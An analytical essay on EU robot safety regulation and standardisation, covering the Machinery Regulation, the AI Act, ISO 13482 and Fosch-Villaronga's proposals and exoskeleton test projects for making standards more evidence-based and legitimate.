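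Legislators also changed what standards have to cover. The new essential requirements address the psychological stress that people may suffer from interacting with a machine in a shared space, and the protection of safety systems against corruption, including malicious interference. If a care robot standard neglected mental stress, manufacturers following it would now get no presumption of conformity on that point. For some machines, following a standard is no longer enough. If a robot relies on a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function, its manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national government has designated.

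The European Commission has to publish references to standards again under the new regulation. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out the standards it wants CEN and Cenelec, CEN's electrical counterpart, to write or revise. In April 2026, nine months before the new rules were due to apply, the Commission was still preparing its first list of these references.

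The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also combines broad legal requirements with harmonised standards. As adopted, it lets the Commission write common specifications on grounds like those in the Machinery Regulation, and also when the relevant standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. This additional ground closely resembles the complaint that robot standards protect little beyond physical safety.

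However, the EU has since largely stopped applying the AI Act directly to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body on occupational risks, explains that an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions should apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on standards or common specifications under the AI Act.

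*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions that the Commission has to carry over, and the one on common specifications is not among them. The fundamental rights ground therefore appears not to carry over from the AI Act. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to medical devices. If both versions of an exoskeleton used AI for safety, the medical one could fall under the AI Act and the non-medical one under machinery law, so the division between them would matter even more than it did in 2019.

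The Commission now also wants to revise the general system. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation that would repeal the current one, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Brussels Times (2026) reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* that the Commission hopes to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and would let other standards organisations contribute. The Commission promises smaller firms a larger part, but three business associations replied in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that small firms need stronger representation than the proposal offers. If companies with a direct commercial interest still struggle to be heard,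 the existing duty to encourage participation has probably done little for the users of care robots.

The Commission can credibly threaten to issue common specifications. In 2022 it issued similar ones for contact lenses and other non-medical products covered by the Medical Devices Regulation. They came more than five years after the regulation's adoption, which is no faster than a typical standards committee. The Commission would probably also need much the same technical experts as ISO's committee.

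## Proposals for joining standards and law, and how they have been tried

Fosch Villaronga and Golia leave the technical drafting to ISO's experts, since a public body would need much the same people. Their three proposals aim to give lawmakers more technical knowledge and make standards more legitimate.

### Steering experts from outside

The proposals rest on systems theory, mainly as developed by the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner. In this theory, each social system follows its own logic, so engineers ask whether a design works and how likely it is to injure someone, while politicians ask whether enough people will agree to a rule. Engineers can measure the force a robot exerts, but how much risk to accept is a political choice, and a parliament cannot make a force limit safe by voting for it. On this view, a state is unlikely to achieve a political goal by simply ordering engineers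 to pursue it. It can do better by changing the conditions under which engineers make decisions, so that they have to deal with other people's concerns in their own work.

Teubner thinks this requires the expert body to change how it learns, for instance by including patients and consumers in its internal discussions. At the same time, it has to face pressure from courts, regulators, unions, campaigners or public opinion, because otherwise a committee can ignore the newcomers.

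Fosch Villaronga and Golia illustrate this with the courts. Suppose the tray-carrying robot knocks over an 85-year-old, who sues, and the company replies that it followed a recognised standard and therefore best practice. The judge would accept this defence only if affected outsiders, such as patients or consumers, had helped to write the standard, or if its content respected basic values such as human dignity. Otherwise the company would have to defend its design in some other way. This would give manufacturers a reason to want patients' groups on the standards committee, without the judge having to set any force limits.

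This is a clever use of a judge's limited technical knowledge, but it may penalise the wrong party, since the company in court may have had no influence over who sat on ISO's committee. A committee could also invite one patients' group and outvote it every time, and years later a judge would struggle to establish how much the group had influenced the standard. The condition also would not affect the presumption of conformity, which EU legislation attaches to a harmonised standard regardless of who helped write it.

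### The three proposals

The first proposal is to pool what companies already know about their robots' risks. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required an impact assessment before certain risky uses of personal data, so the maker of a care robot with a camera may have to write down what could go wrong and what it has done about it. At present, companies use these assessments mainly to show that they complied, and lawmakers learn little from them. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia would put the findings in a shared repository open to data protection authorities, city councils and perhaps a future European robot agency. Officials could look up a type of robot, see which risks its makers had reported and which remedies they had tried, and issue guidelines from time to time as temporary benchmarks.

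They admit that this would take a lot of time and money at first, but expect automation to help. The bigger problem is probably that companies have a reason to write less in their assessments if they know that regulators, and perhaps one day a claimant's lawyers, will read them. The proposal includes no protection for companies that report a problem honestly. Because these assessments deal with personal data, officials would also need another source of information about collisions and falls.

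The second proposal concerns laws already in force, which the EU evaluates to see whether they have worked, were efficient and still meet the need. Developers would record the obstacles that existing and new rules created for them, and regulators would use these records in the next evaluation. An exoskeleton company could report, for example, that it had spent months finding out whether its product was a medical device.

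Fosch-Villaronga and Golia cite earlier research suggesting that such evaluations often follow a political agenda and leave a law's basic premises unexamined. They hope wider participation would change this. But although they call the proposal stakeholder participation, the people they ask to report are developers. Developers notice rules that delay a product and are less likely to complain that a rule protects users too little, so the proposal could strengthen the group that already has the most influence.

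The third proposal deals with codes of conduct, which a company can currently adopt and then ignore. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution included a code for robotics engineers, another for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Fosch Villaronga and Golia suggest three ways of attaching consequences to codes like these:

- *Regulation.* A law could impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that fail to adopt and carry out an internal code modelled on the public one. The precedent they offer is a French law of 2017 that requires large companies to guard against human rights abuses in their supply chains.
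- *Contract and criminal law.* Judges could read ethical codes into existing legal terms such as "good faith". In a Brazilian case known as *Ajax*, a criminal judge drew on World Health Organization standards to assess a company's responsibility.
- *Publicity.* The state could make robot companies declare which codes they follow, or publish a list of those that follow none. It could also bar such companies from public contracts.

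A public list is cheap to run, but a company can stay off it by adopting the weakest code available. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia concede that compulsory transparency often falls short because authorities administer it badly and companies find ways around it. They add that it works better when campaigners and litigants keep up the pressure.

Penalties raise a different problem, because some principles in the Parliament's code, such as beneficence, are too vague for a court to punish anyone for breaching them. Industry codes can be more precise, but enforcing them would give private rules more force without giving the public any more say in them. The proposal therefore works best if a public body writes a detailed model code, but that would again depend on lawmakers, whose technical knowledge Fosch-Villaronga and Golia doubt.

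### LIAISON: collecting developers' complaints

Fosch-Villaronga, by then at Leiden, tried out parts of the first two proposals in LIAISON, a small EU-funded project. LIAISON was part of COVR, a larger project on robots that work close to people, which had built an online toolkit for finding the relevant laws and standards. *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes a plan in which developers would look up the rules and report whatever did not fit their robots. The researchers would then pass these reports on to the people who write the rules.

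In practice, the researchers gathered most of the complaints by hand. They reviewed the literature on ISO 13482 and two other standards, one for rehabilitation robots and one for highly automated farm machinery. They also met representatives of ISO and the European Commission, sent online surveys and ran workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in April 2021. They used a Google Sheets file as the shared repository.

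*Policy brief for standard and policymakers* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) reports survey results from groups of 13 to 33 people. Of 26 people who described their experience with standards, 70% applied several to their devices, 45% said their robot did not fit the standard's category, and 40% did not know whether their robot was a medical device. In a group of 15, everyone said they understood the difference between a standard and a law, but about a third were confused about it. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and in another set of 15 answers, 60% disagreed that this was too slow. Some workshop participants feared that more frequent changes would make standards less dependable.

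These figures are only rough. The researchers may have misstated the size of some groups, because no whole number of people out of 26 rounds to 40%, while eight out of 20 is exactly 40%. They recruited largely through robotics networks, and found that surveys drew few replies from developers in particular.

The individual complaints are more useful than the percentages. One respondent who worked on exoskeletons did not know whether to follow medical device law. ISO 13482 gives no criteria for when the risk from a robot's wrong decisions becomes unacceptable. The researchers also found no guidance in standards on how makers of rehabilitation robots should take the measurements that validate safety functions. The farm machinery standard covers large autonomous machines but not small robots. Workshop participants disagreed about whether robots counted as agricultural machinery. A committee could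 fix most of these problems fairly easily once it knew about them.

A representative of the ISO group revising ISO 13482 said that cooperation with LIAISON could be very useful. But Drukarch and colleagues do not report that the project changed any of the three standards. They also complain about gaps in a "2020 revised standard", which did not exist. They may have meant a technical report on test methods that ISO issued that year.

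LIAISON also did little to involve the people standards committees leave out. The researchers recommend involving patients' and consumer organisations early, and some interest groups attended a workshop, but the published findings are mostly about developers' difficulties.

### PROPELLING: testing the standard on people

A related project, PROPELLING, looked for evidence that developers might lack. Engineers normally use a test laboratory to check a robot against a standard. In *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies*, Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) proposed using the laboratory to check the standard as well. They chose leg exoskeletons and three hazards that they thought ISO 13482 handled poorly.

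One risk was fear of falling. Someone who has not walked for years may be frightened of a machine that makes them stand up, and may then not walk in the way the machine requires. Another risk was collision, because the wearer can walk into a table, but ISO treats collisions with walls and other obstacles as not applicable to exoskeletons fastened to the body.

The third was the protective stop. Stopping usually makes a tray carrier safer, but an exoskeleton that stops halfway up a staircase may cause its wearer to fall. Calleja and colleagues found little in the standard on when such a stop should happen or what the wearer should do afterwards. Some exoskeletons have the stop control on the back, which suggests that somebody else has to reach it.

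The tests took place over two separate weeks at Los Madroños Hospital in Madrid, with an exoskeleton called the Exo-H3. *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2023) reports on three volunteers from the first week, though the 2022 paper mentions four. The three were a woman aged 18 to 35, a man aged 45 to 60, and a man in his early seventies who had used a wheelchair for about eight years. The protocol called for about six minutes on a treadmill while sensors recorded heart rate, breathing and the skin's electrical response. Software combined these measurements into a stress score, and the volunteers also answered questionnaires.

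The woman reached the highest possible stress score shortly after starting. She had said beforehand that she was not afraid of falling, but afterwards said she was. The younger man was much less stressed. The exoskeleton was not strong enough to support the wheelchair user, who could have benefited most from it in the group.

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch suggest that walking in the device might be significantly more stressful for women than for men. This is based on a comparison of one woman with one man, who also differed in age and no doubt in other ways, so it is weak evidence of a sex difference. The researchers recognised that they needed more people and recruited eight men and eight women for the second week. Most were students, interns or researchers with some connection to the test programme, so they were not typical of people who need help walking.

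In the second week, the volunteers were to stand up, sit down and walk on slopes while an operator triggered the protective stop from a tablet. They knew the stop would happen but not when. Three of the 16 could not take part because the exoskeleton did not fit them. It was too small for one man's shoulders, back and abdomen, and a slightly built woman would have slipped through it. It would not close over the chest of the third, who had a short trunk. Among those who took part, women with wider hips or larger breasts found the device very uncomfortable and at times painful.

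This poor fit is the project's most convincing result. Designers of leg exoskeletons typically work from thigh length and hip width, which is not enough for a device that also encloses the trunk. But Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch acknowledge that such problems kept them from reaching their original goals on fear of falling and protective stops. The Exo-H3 is also a research platform, so its fit is weak evidence about products certified under ISO 13482.

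Laboratory tests can also understate risk. Researchers in earlier exoskeleton trials often concluded there was no risk of falling because nobody had fallen. Calleja and colleagues cite a review suggesting that the overhead harnesses used in those trials, which people do not have at home, may have removed the risk.

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch ended by recommending updates to ISO 13482, none of which has entered the published edition. The 2024 draft's additions on exoskeletons and mental stress are in line with what the researchers wanted, but that alone does not show that the committee got either idea from them.

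### A market for standards

While these projects were producing results, Fosch-Villaronga also suggested a very different remedy. In *Experimenting with competing techno-legal standards for robotics*, the 2022 letter criticising standards bodies for bearing no liability, Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo (2022) also consider what would happen if those bodies were liable. They propose that private companies compete to write standards and license them to robot makers, much as they might license software.

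One such company might specialise in exoskeletons for children. It would pay for research on children's bodies because manufacturers hoping to sell to that market would buy a standard that kept them out of trouble. Courts would have the final say on the standard's quality. If it missed a hazard and a child was hurt, the company could owe damages and might go bankrupt. Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo regard such failures as essential, since competition would gradually remove the most harmful standards.

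In 2019, Fosch-Villaronga and Golia wanted outsiders affected by a standard to sit on the committee that writes it. Under the proposal discussed here, they would not join the committee, and the seller would look after their interests because neglecting them would cost it money. This would at least make standards bodies liable, which they currently are not.

But the customers in this market are manufacturers, not patients. A manufacturer may well prefer an undemanding standard if injured users rarely sue, and sellers may never find it worthwhile to invest in standards for a small or poor group. A bankrupt seller cannot compensate anyone unless the law also requires it to carry insurance. A new seller would also have to compete without a presumption of conformity, which EU law reserves for standards from the recognised European organisations. Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo give no example of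 such a market in operation.

They also do not claim that competition would make standards democratic. They call legitimacy a political and constitutional matter and leave it to national and EU legislators. Competition would distribute influence by purchasing power, so it is a poor answer to the complaint that industry has too much influence.

### From experiment to rule

By 2025 Fosch-Villaronga had returned to evidence. In *Science for Robot Policy*, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a five-step path from experiment to rule. Applied to the exoskeleton that stops on the stairs, it would work roughly like this:

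1. Researchers identify the risk and rank it against others.
2. They study it in simulators, testing zones, "living labs" (where people try out technology in realistic surroundings) and eventually the market.
3. They turn the measurements into information relevant to policy, such as how often wearers fall when the device stops on a step.
4. They refine this into knowledge that a policymaker can act on, for instance by comparing ways to prevent the falls.
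5. Legislators or standards committees use the results to revise the rule.

The model draws on fields where the EU already uses evidence this way, including food, medicines and consumer protection. For example, behavioural research informed an EU ban on manipulative web design in the online sale of financial services. Robotics is behind these fields. ISO acknowledged in its 2020 technical report that its test methods for care robots had not been widely implemented or evaluated.

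So far, practical support for the model comes mainly from projects by the researchers who proposed it. Fosch-Villaronga worked on both LIAISON and PROPELLING, and has a European Research Council grant for SAFE & SOUND, another project with the same aim, according to Leiden University's *Accounting for diversity in robot design, testbeds, and safety standardisation*. The two earlier projects produced recommendations, but neither has been shown to have completed the last step. A standards committee that used the method and recorded what it changed as a result would provide much better evidence, especially if the researchers involved had no stake in the model.

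Even a successful model would not settle who decides which risks are acceptable. Researchers can measure how often people fall on the stairs, but not how many falls are acceptable in return for being able to climb them. Ranking the risks is also partly a political choice. If researchers rank falls above loneliness because falls are easier to count, they have made a choice that users might have made differently. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They want wide consultation and quote other scholars' warning that some risks are "not scientifically measurable threats of physical harm" but threats to human rights.

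Better evidence could still help people who have no seat on the committee. A patients' group that can show that three of 16 volunteers could not wear an exoskeleton has a stronger case than one that can only complain about exclusion in general. But someone must also be accountable for how the evidence is used. Calleja and colleagues cite Mexico's tax on sugary drinks, which followed data on rising sugar consumption and obesity. Elected legislators adopted that tax, and voters who disliked it could vote against them. Equally good data on exoskeletons would inform ISO's working group, but it would give the people who wear the machines no more power over what the group did with it.
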